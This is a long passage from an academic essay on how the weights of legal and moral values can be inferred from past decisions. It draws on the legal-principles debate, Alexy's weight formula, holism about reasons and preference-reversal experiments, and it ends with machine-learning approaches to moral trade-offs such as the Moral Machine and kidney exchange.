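Larry Alexander and Ken Kress attacked this view in *Against Legal Principles*, first published in 1995. They argue that legal principles combine the faults of rules and of morality. Such principles give less guidance than rules because nobody has fixed their wording or weight, and they may be morally wrong because they have to justify past mistakes. Alexander's *Bad Beginnings* takes its title from the same problem.

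Their *argument from fit* goes further and claims that past decisions make no difference to what the principles require in new cases. We can set it out in five steps:

1. Legal principles are the morally best principles that fit the past decisions.
2. Some past decisions were morally wrong, so the correct moral principles don't fit them all.
3. We can repair the fit by adding an exception for each wrong decision and changing nothing else.
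4. The repaired principles fit the past and give the morally right answer in every new case, so no others that fit can be better.
5. Legal principles therefore always agree with correct moral principles in new cases.

Perry quotes their description of the result as "morally correct principles with exceptions corresponding precisely to those mistakes".

We can try this on the camera board's first four decisions. Suppose that a point of privacy is in fact worth two points of safety, and a point of cost is worth 0.4 points of safety. Then the board was wrong to approve Scheme A but right in its other three decisions. We can make the weights fit all four decisions by lowering the weight of privacy to 1 for Scheme A alone. The rule in the last column also fits all four, but it gives privacy a weight of 1 for every scheme. Scheme H is a new scheme that is like A except that its privacy loss is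 3 instead of 4.

| Scheme | Board's decision | Correct weights | Repaired weights | One fixed weight that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | approved | −2.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| B | rejected | −8.4 | −8.4 | −2.4 |
| C | approved | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| D | rejected | −2.0 | −2.0 | −1.0 |
| E | new | −2.4 | −2.4 | 2.6 |
| H | new | −0.8 | −0.8 | 2.2 |

The repaired weights reproduce all four decisions and give the same results as the correct weights on both new schemes. So if judges can add exceptions freely, the argument works, and the board's mistake over A has no effect on E.

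It doesn't work if privacy must have the same weight in every case. No weight for privacy above 1.44 is then consistent with the record, so the board can't use the correct figure of 2 and has to approve E.

The weights that the record leaves open support Alexander and Kress's argument, so the record doesn't necessarily add anything just by ruling out many others. Suppose the correct privacy weight were 1.2. It would fit the record without any repair, so a judge looking for the morally best weights that fit would use it. The record doesn't settle Scheme F, so under the rationalisation model a judge would settle it on moral grounds.

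Scheme H is harder for them to explain. The repaired weights lead to approving A and rejecting H, although H has the same safety gain and cost as A and intrudes less. This violates the a fortiori inference, which most accounts of precedent require at a minimum. Alexander could accept this result, because he thinks only rules bind later courts, and the board laid down none. Approving H would also repeat a mistake. But anyone who thinks the board owes H's supplier the same treatment as A's must reject step 3, at least for exceptions as narrow as this one.

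Dworkin would reject it too. He thought the state should act on one coherent set of principles, and an exception made only to accommodate an old mistake doesn't belong to any such set. Perry adds that nobody could believe the repaired theory as a theory of morality, so it can't plausibly explain what equal treatment means.

Alexander and Kress answer that equality depends on the moral theory we start from. If the board should have rejected both A and H under the correct theory, rejecting H treats its supplier properly. Each applicant also gets the decision-maker's best view at the time. I don't think this adequately answers the losing supplier, who could fairly ask why its less intrusive scheme did worse than A. But it shows that "treat like cases alike" can't settle the argument without an account of which cases are alike.

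### When nobody knows the right answer

Step 4 assumes that someone knows the correct moral principles and their weights. The repaired column in the table needs the figure of 2, and a clerk who already had that figure would have little reason to study the board's record. Perry's main reply is that judges in hard cases face several more or less plausible moral theories, so telling them to apply the correct one doesn't help. If Julia is unsure whether Jasper was right, following him gives her a reasonable chance of being right and treats the two women consistently, whereas departing from him is certain to treat them inconsistently.

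Alexander and Kress also argue that a morally incorrect principle has no true weight, so any weight a judge assigns it is arbitrary. Perry replies that each plausible moral theory gives its own principles rough weights. In his example, Julia can understand Jasper's principle and work out roughly how far it extends without sharing it. He adds that even the correct theory would give only rough weights.

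They also argue that judges can take account of the past without legal principles, by giving weight to the expectations that old decisions created. If people spent money because of a mistaken ruling, a later court can count that as a reason to leave the ruling in place. But Perry points out that people are justified in relying on a ruling only if courts have already encouraged the expectation that they will follow precedent. Such expectations therefore can't be the original reason for following it.

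Perry replies well to the claim that the past adds nothing, but his replies don't make weights easy to recover. In his model, a judge keeps an old weight unless she is confident enough to change it. Two judges with the same record and the same moral views could therefore reach different results because one is more confident.

Alexander and Kress replied to Perry in the same volume of the *Iowa Law Review*, and both later developed their case. Kress (1999) writes in *Coherentist Methodology is Morally Better Than Either its Proponents Or its Critics Think* that he knows of no persuasive argument that legal principles should have to fit past law closely. If the requirement were looser, judges with good moral judgement would do justice more often, but judges with poor judgement would do more harm.

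In *Legal Objectivity and the Illusion of Legal Principles*, Alexander (2008) argues that the law exists to settle moral controversies, and needs determinate rules to do so even if they sometimes conflict with morality. This is a serious answer to Perry, because uncertainty about morality is also a reason to lay down a clear rule. In *Riggs*, though, following the clear rule would have given the farm to the murderer.

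### Weight as a product of practice

The legal philosopher Mitchell Berman rejects the first step of the argument from fit. In *For Legal Principles* (2017), he says that even if Alexander and Kress have shown that legal principles can't morally justify the law, they haven't cast doubt on another kind of principle. Principles of this kind have weight, but they exist because of what people in a legal system do, and they needn't be the morally best principles that fit anything.

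Berman (2022), in *How Practices Make Principles, and How Principles Make Rules*, argues that legal practice creates weighted principles in much the same way as social practice creates customs, and that those principles help determine the legal rules. Berman mentions communities in the American Midwest where a guest should decline a host's offer twice before accepting. Nobody enacted this norm, and it would exist even if it were silly.

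*Dworkin versus Hart Revisited* (Berman, 2021) revises Hart's account of law. It argues that how principles operate is a bigger problem for Hart than the fact that they exist. Hart thought a rule could become law by meeting a test that officials accept, such as enactment by the legislature. Such a test works as a checklist, whereas principles contribute by degrees and can outweigh one another. Berman therefore allows rules to emerge from weighing as well. He also drops the requirement that judges agree on the fundamental standards, since practice in a large legal system is often messy and full of conflict.

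If Berman is right, the moral weight of privacy doesn't affect its legal weight in the camera example. Its moral weight could be 2 even though the practice of the town's officials gave it a legal weight of about 1. A judge might still have a moral reason to depart from the law, but she couldn't claim that privacy's legal weight had been 2 all along.

It is less clear that practice can fix weights precisely. Dworkin objected early on that custom seems too crude to give each principle a determinate weight, and Perry agrees. But some cases can be decided without precise weights. If practice placed the privacy and cost weights somewhere in the board's feasible region, the law would require approval of E and leave F undecided. Berman's account is therefore more convincing when a wide range of weights gives the same answer than in close cases, where lawyers most want to know the weights.

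Waldron also questions whether principles come out of practice at all. Lawyers say that principles *emerge* from many decisions, but somebody has to state each one for the first time. If a lawyer cites an earlier case that used the principle, we can still ask where that case got it. He gives the example of a courtroom where each side's lawyer can produce an impressive principle for the result the client wants. His third lecture uses *Trump v United States*, the Supreme Court's 2024 decision on presidential immunity, as an example of courts constructing grand principles almost to order.

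A principle's weight, like the reasons for a precedent, is easier to trust if courts have relied on it repeatedly, especially when it led to results they disliked.

Waldron is just as sceptical about the weights of moral principles. Alexander and Kress thought that anyone who understood a moral principle would also grasp its weight, and that legal principles lacked this advantage. Waldron replies that intuition gives us "whatever answer we want or need". If he is right, judges can't simply consult morality for the weights they can't find in precedent.

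### Alexy's weight formula

Robert Alexy, whose theory of principles Araszkiewicz and colleagues used for their smog model, holds that a court that resolves a conflict between two principles establishes that one takes precedence *under stated conditions*. Those conditions then become a rule for later cases. Alexy doesn't look for a general weight or ranking of the principles.

One of his examples is a 1973 decision of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. A broadcaster planned a documentary about the murder of four soldiers, and one of the men convicted was about to leave prison. The court said that the public's interest in information generally takes priority when a serious crime is current news. But it stopped this programme because the crime was no longer current and the broadcast would endanger the man's return to society. The resulting rule forbids repeat reports that meet those conditions.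 It doesn't settle whether privacy outweighs information in general, so a case with different conditions needs a new judgement.

Alexy later proposed a formula for making that judgement:

relative weight of the first principle = (interference × abstract weight × reliability for the first principle) ÷ (interference × abstract weight × reliability for the second)

*Interference* is how much a decision against the principle would harm it in this case. *Abstract weight* is the principle's importance apart from the case, and *reliability* is how sure we are of the facts and judgements behind the claim. Light, moderate and serious interference score 1, 2 and 4. Reliability scores 1, ½ or ¼. The first principle prevails if the result is above 1, and the second if it is below 1.

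Alexy applies this scale to a case about the German satirical magazine *Titanic*, which had called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born murderer" and, in a later issue, a "cripple". A lower court awarded him 12,000 marks in damages, and the magazine complained to the Constitutional Court that the award violated its freedom of expression. Alexy treats the abstract weights and the reliability as equal on both sides, so they cancel out.

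| Insult | Harm to free expression from damages | Harm to the officer without damages | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "born murderer" | serious (4) | moderate (2) | 4 ÷ 2 = 2, so free expression prevails |
| "cripple" | serious (4) | serious (4) | 4 ÷ 4 = 1, a tie |

The court disallowed damages for the first insult and allowed them for the second. In a tie, free expression doesn't take precedence, so the Constitutional Court had no ground to overturn the award.

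The formula reproduces both outcomes, but it would also do so with other numbers. Suppose the officer's personal rights had twice the abstract weight of free expression, and calling him a "born murderer" interfered with them only lightly. The first result would still be 4 ÷ (1 × 2) = 2. The second would be 4 ÷ (4 × 2) = ½, and the officer would still get damages. As with privacy in *Carney*, the decisions don't show whether a court gave a value more weight or graded the interference as more serious.

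The choice of scale can also change the outcome of a case. Suppose a law seriously benefits health, but with a reliability of only ½, and is certain to interfere moderately with trade. On Alexy's scale the two sides tie, at 4 × ½ = 2 against 2. If "serious" scored 3 instead of 4, health would score 1.5 and lose. Alexy chose numbers that double because he thinks a principle resists interference more and more strongly as the interference grows. He may well be right, but the *Titanic* rulings fit either scale.

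The philosopher Jürgen Habermas objected that courts have no rational standards for this kind of weighing, so they do it arbitrarily or out of habit. Others reject the type of principle that Alexy's theory needs. In *Resuscitation of a Phantom?*, Poscher continues a dispute with Alexy that began in 2003, when Poscher criticised the sharp division between principles and rules. Alexander denies that any norm could play the part that Dworkin or Alexy gives to principles.

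Alexy answers the charge of arbitrariness by saying that each number stands for a judgement, such as "this is a serious interference", which a court has to support with reasons. Some of these judgements are easy to defend. A law that requires health warnings on cigarette packets clearly interferes less with the tobacco trade than a ban on cigarettes would. Like a syllogism, the formula shows how a conclusion follows from such judgements, but not whether the judgements are correct.

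This is a reasonable defence of weighing, but it means that judges supply the numbers. Precedent can still limit their choice. After the *Titanic* decision, a German court would struggle to call the same insult to another disabled officer a light interference. It wouldn't need to know whether the right score was 2 or 4 to see that the officer had a strong claim.

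## Whether a value keeps the same weight from case to case

After the *Titanic* rulings, a German court could apply the same judgement to another disabled officer because the two cases would be nearly identical. Applying a weight to a less similar case requires the stronger assumption that a value contributes the same amount whatever else is present. Under this assumption, if a point of privacy counts for 0.9 points of safety at the bus station, it also counts for 0.9 outside a school, at a protest, and in a car park where everyone has agreed to be filmed. The camera board's clerk assumed this when she calculated her weights.

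### Adding up separate effects

Philosophers often test whether a factor matters by comparing two cases that differ in nothing else. In 1975 James Rachels used this method to argue that killing is no worse in itself than letting someone die. In his example, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same to his own cousin, but finds him already unconscious under the water and lets him drown. Smith seems to behave no worse than Jones, so Rachels concluded that if most killings are worse than most cases of letting die, other factors must explain the difference.

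Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, objects to generalising from this one pair to all other cases. Doing so assumes that a morally relevant factor must make a difference in every pair of cases that differ only in that factor. That would be true if an act's moral status were the sum of the separate effects of its factors, because removing one factor would then always change the total by the same amount. Kagan thinks we have no right to assume that the effects add up in this way.

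One of his objections is that other pairs of cases give the opposite result. Suppose a man will wreck his boat on some rocks if he changes course. In one version he must change course to avoid running over a swimmer, and in the other he must do so to reach a drowning swimmer. Many people think it much worse to run over the swimmer than to let the drowning one die. By Rachels's method, we would have to conclude from this pair that killing is always worse than letting die, and from the bath cases that it never is. We could resolve the contradiction by rejecting our reaction to one of the pairs or by giving up the method.

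Kagan also asks why we should add factors up instead of, say, multiplying them. Suppose, for example, that everyone whose windows face a proposed camera has consented to it.

| How consent works | Scheme with a privacy loss of 6 | Scheme that films nobody |
|---|---|---|
| Adds 6 points | −6 + 6 = 0 | 0 + 6 = 6 |
| Multiplies the privacy loss by zero | −6 × 0 = 0 | 0 × 0 = 0 |

Both rules explain why the board might accept an intrusive camera that the residents want. But the first rule also implies, absurdly, that the residents' consent would be a strong reason to install a camera that films nobody.

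Kagan's argument limits what we can learn from past judgements, even from an ideal comparison. If two schemes differ only by one point of privacy and the board approves just the less intrusive one, that point was decisive at that level of safety and cost. We need a further assumption to say how much weight it would have at other levels.

### Reasons that change direction

The philosopher W.D. Ross held in 1930 that some considerations, such as breaking a promise, always count against an act. He thought their weight depends on the circumstances and that no general rules could settle it. Jonathan Dancy goes further, arguing that a consideration can stop counting altogether or start counting for the other side. This view is *holism about reasons*, and Dancy calls the opposing view *atomism*.

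Berker (2007), in *Particular Reasons*, gives two of the examples that holists use:

- The pleasure we would get from doing something is usually a reason to do it. If Tyler tortures a cat for fun, his pleasure seems to count against what he does.
- If I borrowed a book from you, that is usually a reason to return it to you. If you had stolen the book, it may be no reason at all.

The camera board could face a similar problem. Having many people in view normally counts against a camera, because the camera will film more people who have done nothing wrong. On a station platform where crowds have crushed passengers, it may count in the camera's favour. A clerk who had learned the weight of "people in view" from quiet streets would then have both its sign and its size wrong.

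Context can also affect whether a fact helps or harms a value. Araszkiewicz (2011), in *Values and Factors in Legal Balancing*, gives the example of Poland's 1989 elections. Senate elections were free, but the communist government kept the right to appoint many members of the lower chamber. This arrangement was bad for democracy by Western standards, but good for it compared with what Poland had before. Araszkiewicz also notes that one constitutional value may take priority over another under one set of facts and yield to it under a different set. That fits Alexy's view that courts establish precedence only under stated conditions.

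However, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), holism is only the claim that anything that is a reason in one case could behave differently in another. Holism could therefore be true even if privacy kept the same weight in every case the board ever hears. The examples show that we can't assume that a value's weight is constant, but they don't show how often weights change in practice. A board that mostly hears cases about bus stations and car parks may seldom see anything as strange as a torturer's pleasure.

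### Whether anything is left to weigh

Dancy also denies that we can always find the right answer by adding up the reasons in a case. He is one of the *particularists*, who doubt that morality depends on general principles. Berker takes them to hold that no finite formula of any kind describes how reasons combine. Berker argues that someone who accepts both this claim and holism cannot explain what a reason is.

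One explanation he considers is that a reason against lying is something that would make a lie wrong if nothing else in the case mattered. But whether a lie would be wrong in those conditions doesn't depend on which case we started from. The reason would therefore count against lying in every case, which holism denies.

Holists also can't define a reason for an act as something that would leave the act less right if we took it away, because taking one fact away may change the weight of the others. In Dancy's example, I do something for a friend partly because of our friendship. Doing it for someone who isn't a friend might be even better. Our friendship can therefore be a reason for the act even if I would have more reason to do it without the friendship.

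The last explanation is closest to the way we have used weights. A reason in favour pushes the total up and a reason against pushes it down. Berker shows that this depends on how the reasons combine. Suppose there is a reason of strength 3 against an act and a reason of strength 4 for it:

| Rule | Total with both reasons | Total without the reason against |
|---|---|---|
| Add the two | −3 + 4 = 1 | 4 |
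| Cube the first, then add | −27 + 4 = −23 | 4 |
| Square the first, then add | 9 + 4 = 13 | 4 |

Under the third rule, the "reason against" raises the total from 4 to 13, so it makes little sense to call it a reason against. Berker calls a rule *quasi-additive* if every reason for always raises the total and every reason against always lowers it, as in the first two rows. Most possible rules are not quasi-additive. A particularist who says that nobody could write the rule down has no obvious grounds for being sure that it is.

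Many particularists would answer that a reason can favour an action directly, without contributing to a judgement that the action is right. For example, someone may see a reason to jump and do so without judging that jumping is right. But we are inferring weights from a record of judgements, so reasons of this kind wouldn't help us.

Berker's argument doesn't show that weights are constant. A board could give privacy more weight near schools than near car parks and still add up the reasons in each place. The clerk could still estimate both weights. She needs some regularity, either in how facts give rise to reasons or in how reasons combine. Without any, "the weight of privacy" would not refer to anything she could estimate.

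### Describing the reasons more fully

A common reply to holism is that a reason seems to change its weight only because we have described it carelessly. If the reason in favour of an act is non-sadistic pleasure, then Tyler's sadistic pleasure was never an example of that reason, and the reason hasn't switched from counting for an act to counting against it.

The same reply works for an example inspired by Kant, which Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, discusses. It is better for a virtuous person to be happy than unhappy, but better for a vicious person to be unhappy than happy. Happiness seems to count in opposite directions. The philosopher Schwarz suggests that what matters here is whether people get what they deserve. We can check this by giving happiness a weight of 2, and adding 5 when people get what they deserve and subtracting 5 when they don't:

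| | Happy | Unhappy |
|---|---|---|
| Virtuous person | 2 + 5 = 7 | 0 − 5 = −5 |
| Vicious person | 2 − 5 = −3 | 0 + 5 = 5 |

The totals match Kant's ranking, and both weights stay the same throughout. Schwarz thinks we should treat additivity as a constraint on how we think about value, and revise our list of values if they turn out not to be additive.

A better description can help. If the clerk replaces "people filmed" with "people filmed without their agreement", she can explain both the car park and the bus station with one weight, and can apply it to the next scheme that the residents have agreed to.

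But Brown shows that for any way of valuing complete situations, however irregular, there is an additive one that agrees with it almost entirely. It divides a situation into parts such as "this person is virtuous or happy" and gives each part its own value. He therefore suggests that Kagan identified only a "naive" additive fallacy, the mistake of adding up parts that overlap. His result also means that we can't tell whether weights will carry over to new cases just because some description gives each part a fixed value. Brown's method needs as many basic parts as there are complete situations, so we can't use it to work out the value of a new situation we haven't already valued.

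We therefore need to check whether a description chosen to fit the old cases also fits cases that weren't used to choose it. A description based on consent probably would, because we know independently why consent matters. An exception added to fit one awkward vote, such as "people filmed, except on the second Tuesday in March", might fit that vote perfectly but would be useless for later cases.

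### Default weights with exceptions

We could instead keep the simple description and treat its weight as a default. Dancy says that some reasons "arrive switched on", although circumstances can switch them off. McKeever and Ridge (2007), in *Turning on Default Reasons*, explain why a holist, who thinks any feature can count for or against an act in the right context, needs something like this. Without it, pain seems no more closely connected to morality than the colour of someone's shoelaces. With defaults, the holist can say that pain's counting against an act needs no further explanation, but that something has to explain why it counts in favour, as it might when it is part of an athletic achievement.

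McKeever and Ridge argue that the difference between default reasons and other reasons can't lie in the nature of the reasons themselves, because we can describe the same view either way. If we say that pleasure counts unless it is sadistic, we treat it as a default reason. If we say that it counts only if it is not sadistic, it needs a further condition and so isn't a default reason. McKeever and Ridge accept that we can still use defaults for practical purposes, but they prefer to reject the idea that almost anything could be a reason.

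*A Holist Balance Scale* defends a version of holism that is compatible with weighing. Each consideration has a fixed default weight, and its weight in a particular case depends on both that default and the context. In the board's case, privacy might have a default weight of 1, but a weight of 0 when there is consent and 2 near a school. The clerk could check each adjustment against the record.

I think this is the best approach for the camera board, because anyone who says that privacy counts for less in a particular place has to explain why. Its weakness is that the list of exceptions comes from cases the board has already thought about. If nobody has ever proposed cameras at a protest, protests won't be on the list, and the clerk can't assume that the default weight applies there. Adding "and anything else that makes a difference" to the list would protect the rule from every counterexample,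 but the clerk could no longer use it to decide new cases.

### What interactions cost

Each exception or interaction adds another number to estimate. If the board recognises ten values, an additive rule needs ten weights. A rule that also lets every pair of values interact needs another 45, for a total of 55. A rule with a separate number for every combination of values needs 2^10 − 1 = 1,023.

If we apply Dawes's threshold of 15 or 20 observations per measure to interactions as well, which may be optimistic, the record has to grow very quickly:

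| What gets its own number | Numbers to estimate | Decisions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Each value | 10 | 150 to 200 |
| Each value and each pair | 55 | 825 to 1,100 |
| Each value, pair and group of three | 175 | 2,625 to 3,500 |
| Every combination | 1,023 | 15,345 to 20,460 |

A board that hears 30 schemes a year would need at least five years to make enough decisions for the first row and more than 500 years for the last.

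With a freer rule, we can also infer less about new combinations. Suppose the members score schemes instead of just voting on them. A dangerous site alone gets 4, bedroom windows alone get −3 and recording at night alone gets −2. Among the pairs, danger with windows gets 1 and danger with night recording gets 2, which are the sums of their separate scores. But windows with night recording get −8 instead of −5, presumably because people undress at night. The board now considers a scheme with all three features.

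| Rule | Fit to the six old scores | Score for all three features |
|---|---|---|
| Add the three single scores | wrong about windows with night recording | −1 |
| Also allow for pairs | exact | −4 |
| Give every combination its own number | exact | could be anything |

The last rule is just a list of past scores, much like a statement that links complete descriptions of cases to moral verdicts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers on both sides of the debate about principles generally agree that such a statement isn't a moral principle, even if it is true, because it is full of irrelevant detail and doesn't explain the verdicts.

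To choose between these rules, the clerk could set some decisions aside, fit each rule to the rest, and see which best predicts those she set aside. Comparing how well the rules fit the whole record wouldn't work, because adding a term never makes the best possible fit worse. With a short record, she would do better to add only the interactions she has a reason to expect, such as the one between windows and night recording. She has no reason to expect the price of a camera to matter more on a street with trees.

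### Values with no common measure

So far we have assumed that privacy has some weight in each case, even if that weight varies. Joseph Raz argued that some values have no common measure, so there may be no correct trade-off rate between them. The usual argument for this view asks us to imagine someone choosing between becoming a lawyer and becoming a clarinettist:

1. Neither career seems better for her than the other.
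2. If they were exactly equally good, any improvement to one would make it the better choice, so an extra £1,000 a year for the lawyer would settle the matter.
3. The extra £1,000 doesn't settle it.
4. So neither career is better, and they aren't equally good either.

This is the *small-improvement argument*, and Raz took the pattern it describes as the mark of *incommensurability*.

The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks we can compare two options even when neither is better and they aren't equal. In one argument, she asks whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. Mozart was clearly more creative than a very bad sculptor. We can imagine a series of sculptors, each slightly better than the last, that ends with Michelangelo. Chang argues that one small improvement can't turn two artists we can compare into two we can't, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable. She says they are *on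 a par*, a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equally good.

Critics point out that similar reasoning would show that we can never destroy a heap of sand by removing one grain at a time. John Broome thinks cases like these are vague, so it is indeterminate which option is better. A simpler objection to the original argument is that the woman may not know how good each career would be. If her estimates could be out by £20,000 a year, an extra £1,000 would not settle her choice, even if one career was in fact better.

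Whichever explanation is right, a forced choice between such options may not reveal a weight. Suppose any weight from 0.8 to 1.2 for a point of privacy is reasonable, and none is uniquely correct. A scheme with a safety gain of 5 and a privacy loss of 5 then has a total anywhere from +1 to −1. Raising the safety gain to 5.5 changes the range to +1.5 to −0.5, which still doesn't settle whether to approve the scheme.

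The board still has to vote on the original scheme, and it approves it. The clerk would normally turn that vote into the inequality 5 − 5a > 0 and conclude that the weight of privacy, a, is below 1. That would rule out half of the reasonable weights because of a vote that could just as well have gone the other way. The range of feasible weights she calculated earlier reflected how little she knew, and more decisions could narrow it. The range of reasonable weights would remain even if she knew everything about the members' values. The board might decide to treat the vote as a precedent, for the sake of consistency, but then the vote would create the weight rather than give evidence of one the members already held.

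Repeated choices can sometimes reveal this problem. Suppose people choose an extra £1,000 in 99 per cent of choices between otherwise identical law jobs, and choose law over music half the time. Since the two careers seem to tie, the logit model predicts that people will choose law with the extra £1,000 over music 99 per cent of the time. If they still choose it only about half the time, a single scale with the same amount of randomness in every choice can't explain both patterns. That would be a good reason not to use their choices between careers to put a price on music, though it wouldn't show whether people were uncertain or there was no right answer.

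### Weights that change with the question

People's weights can also change when the options stay the same and only the question changes. In *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, first published in 1988, the psychologists Tversky, Sattath and Slovic compared choosing between options with *matching* them. One of their problems concerned two road safety programmes:

| | Deaths per year | Cost |
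|---|---|---|
| Programme X | 500 | $55 million |
| Programme Y | 570 | $12 million |

About two-thirds of the people asked to choose between the two programmes picked X. Other people saw the same table with one of the four figures missing and filled in the figure that would make the programmes equally good. Only 4 per cent of this second group gave answers that implied a preference for X.

X costs $43 million more than Y and prevents 70 more deaths, which is about $614,000 per extra death prevented. The choices suggest that most people would pay more than that to prevent a death, while the matching answers suggest that almost everyone would pay less. Tversky and colleagues called this the *prominence effect*, meaning that when people choose, they give extra weight to the attribute they consider most important. They argued that people can justify a choice by saying that lives matter more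 than money, but that this argument doesn't help them fill in a number.

Recent work has replicated the effect. Persson, Erlandsson and colleagues (2022), in *The prominence effect in health-care priority setting*, ran preregistered experiments on members of the Swedish public and international experts in setting health-care priorities. Participants first identified pairs of treatments they considered equally good, one with a lower health risk and the other with a lower cost. When they later had to choose between the two, the public picked the lower-risk treatment in 92 per cent of choices and the experts in 84 per cent. Random choices would have put both figures at about 50 per cent.

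The participants may still have been consistent. Someone who thinks two treatments are equally good can pick either, and may have a policy of favouring health in a tie. The road safety result is harder to explain this way, because the matching answers implied a definite preference for the programme that most people rejected. But even if people favoured health only to break ties, an analyst who treated each choice as evidence of a trade-off rate would overestimate the weight of health every time.

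*Preference reversals* are another example. Suppose people can have either of two bets:

- an 8 in 9 chance of winning $4
- a 1 in 9 chance of winning $40

Amos Tversky and the economist Richard Thaler reported in 1990 that 71 per cent of people chose the first of two bets, but 67 per cent asked a higher price to sell the second, which had the larger prize. At least 38 per cent therefore chose the first bet but priced the second higher. This is likely because people give the size of the prize more weight when they have to answer in dollars. In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott had tried to discredit earlier results of this kind, partly by using real money, but the reversals persisted.

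At least one result of this type has failed to replicate. In 1993 the psychologist Eldar Shafir gave people problems in which one option was average in every way and the other had both strong advantages and strong drawbacks. In one problem, two parents were seeking custody of a child, and most people chose the more extreme parent both when deciding who should get custody and when deciding who should be refused it. Shafir inferred that people give more weight to advantages when choosing and to drawbacks when rejecting. In 2021, other researchers repeated his eight problems with 1,026 people and found no overall effect. Two problems showed an effect similar to Shafir's, two showed the opposite and four showed none.

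### Unstable values or poor measurement?

Some of these shifts are clearly measurement errors. One cause, as in the experiments on range sensitivity, is that people state importance weights without thinking about how widely the options vary. Suppose a member of the camera board gives safety 60 points out of 100 and cost 40, when the schemes on the list prevent up to 10 injuries and cost up to £10,000. Each injury is then worth 6 points and each £1,000 is worth 4, so preventing an injury is worth £1,500. A new list has the same range of costs but includes schemes that prevent up to 20 injuries, and he gives the same answer. Each injury is now worth 3 points, or £750. He has told the clerk how important safety is in general, and she has treated his answer as a judgement about the schemes on the list, so the lower figure is no reason to think he cares less about injuries.

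The prominence effect is harder to classify because choosing and matching are both sensible ways to find out what people value, and neither is obviously the right standard for checking the other. Some psychologists conclude that people often construct their preferences when asked, rather than recalling ones they already have. If so, the board's members may not have had an exact trade-off rate between safety and privacy before they voted.

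People may still have stable values that limit the trade-off rate to a range, with the question affecting where in that range their answer falls. For example, hardly anyone would spend an extra $43 million to prevent one death instead of 70, however the question was asked. The experiments mostly asked people about unfamiliar, invented problems. Experienced decision-makers might be more consistent, but the experts in Persson and colleagues' study were only slightly less prone to the effect than the public.

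If the clerk wants to predict the board's next vote, she should use its earlier votes rather than the members' answers to a matching exercise, because any extra weight they give to safety when voting will probably affect the next vote too. Before pooling the votes with other kinds of decisions, such as the compensation the board set for residents whose gardens were on camera, she should check that both imply similar weights. If she is instead advising the members on how they ought to vote, she could show them that they gave more weight to preventing an injury when voting than in the matching exercise, and ask which of the two weights they want to change.

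## Learning moral trade-offs from people and from language models

The psychologists who compared choosing with matching wanted to understand how people weigh values. Since about 2016, computer scientists have asked people similar questions so that a machine can apply the answers to cases those people never saw. More recently, researchers have given moral dilemmas to language models to find out which values the models' answers favour.

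### The Moral Machine

The largest collection of such answers comes from the Moral Machine, a website that showed visitors a driverless car whose brakes had failed. In each of a session's 13 dilemmas, the car had to kill one of two groups, such as its passengers or the people on a crossing. The groups contained up to 20 kinds of character, including pregnant women, male athletes, female doctors and dogs. Sometimes the pedestrians were crossing illegally.

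Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used about 18 million of these choices, from 1.3 million people, to build a system that decides new dilemmas:

1. Describe each option by 23 numbers: whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, how many there are of each character, and how many there are in total.
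2. For each person, find the weights that make their choices most probable, using a close relative of the logit model.
3. Average everyone's weights.
4. In a new dilemma, score each option with the average weights and choose the highest.

They meant the system only for cases where the car can't avoid the harm and the law doesn't settle what to do.

In a test on 3,000 dilemmas, the averaged weights picked the same option as a simulated vote among the individual models 98.2 per cent of the time with two options, and 95.1 per cent with ten. Averaging therefore loses little, but the test didn't measure whether the system agrees with the public, because both the average and the simulated vote used the fitted weights. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what the 1.3 million people would have decided together.

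We have good reason to doubt the individual weights. Each person made about 14 choices, too few to determine 23 weights even if the person never makes a mistake. More choices wouldn't determine them all, because the total number of victims is the sum of the 20 character counts. If we add one to the weight on the total and subtract one from the weight on every character, each option keeps the same score. In an artificial test with only ten features, the fitted models picked the right winner 84.3 per cent of the time with 30 choices per voter and 92.4 per cent with 100.

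Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the error to cancel out across so many voters. They also point to a project with a food charity in which a few dozen well-informed people answered questions, many of them up to 100. The project's models predicted about 90 per cent of the choices.

Averaging also gives more influence to people who answer consistently, because their fitted weights are larger. Suppose two voters each lean slightly towards sparing the passengers, with a score difference of 0.5, and a third nearly always spares the pedestrians, with a difference of 2. The average favours the pedestrians by a third of a point, although two of the three voters would have spared the passengers. That may be fair if the third voter was more consistent because she feels more strongly, but she may only have paid more attention.

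*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) objects to any such use of the survey. It notes that Edmond Awad, who worked on both projects, had described the survey's original purpose as purely descriptive. Noothigattu and colleagues themselves ask whether gender and profession should affect who lives. The survey can show that people gave some weight to a victim's profession, but it can't show whether a car should do the same.

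### Breaking ties between kidney patients

A kidney exchange helps patients who have a willing donor with the wrong blood or tissue type. If my donor's kidney suits you and your donor's suits me, we can swap. A computer looks for the set of swaps that gives the most people a transplant, and several sets often tie.

In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues broke these ties with weights taken from public judgements. They first asked 100 people which attributes of a patient should count. Age came first, with 80 mentions, though the instructions had used it as an example. Next came health problems caused by behaviour (53), other health problems (44) and having dependents (18). The researchers left out the last of these.

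Another 289 people then chose between patients who were 30 or 70 years old, had drunk rarely or heavily before diagnosis, and were otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. That makes eight kinds of patient, and everyone judged all 28 pairs. The researchers gave each kind a score such that:

chance of choosing patient 1 over patient 2 = score 1 ÷ (score 1 + score 2)

This is the *Bradley–Terry model*. It is the logit model in another form, with the logarithm of the score as the total.

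| Other attributes | Score at 30 | Score at 70 | Second score as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drank rarely, healthy | 1.000 | 0.070 | 7% |
| Drank rarely, past cancer | 0.236 | 0.024 | 10% |
| Drank heavily, healthy | 0.103 | 0.011 | 11% |
| Drank heavily, past cancer | 0.036 | 0.003 | 8% |

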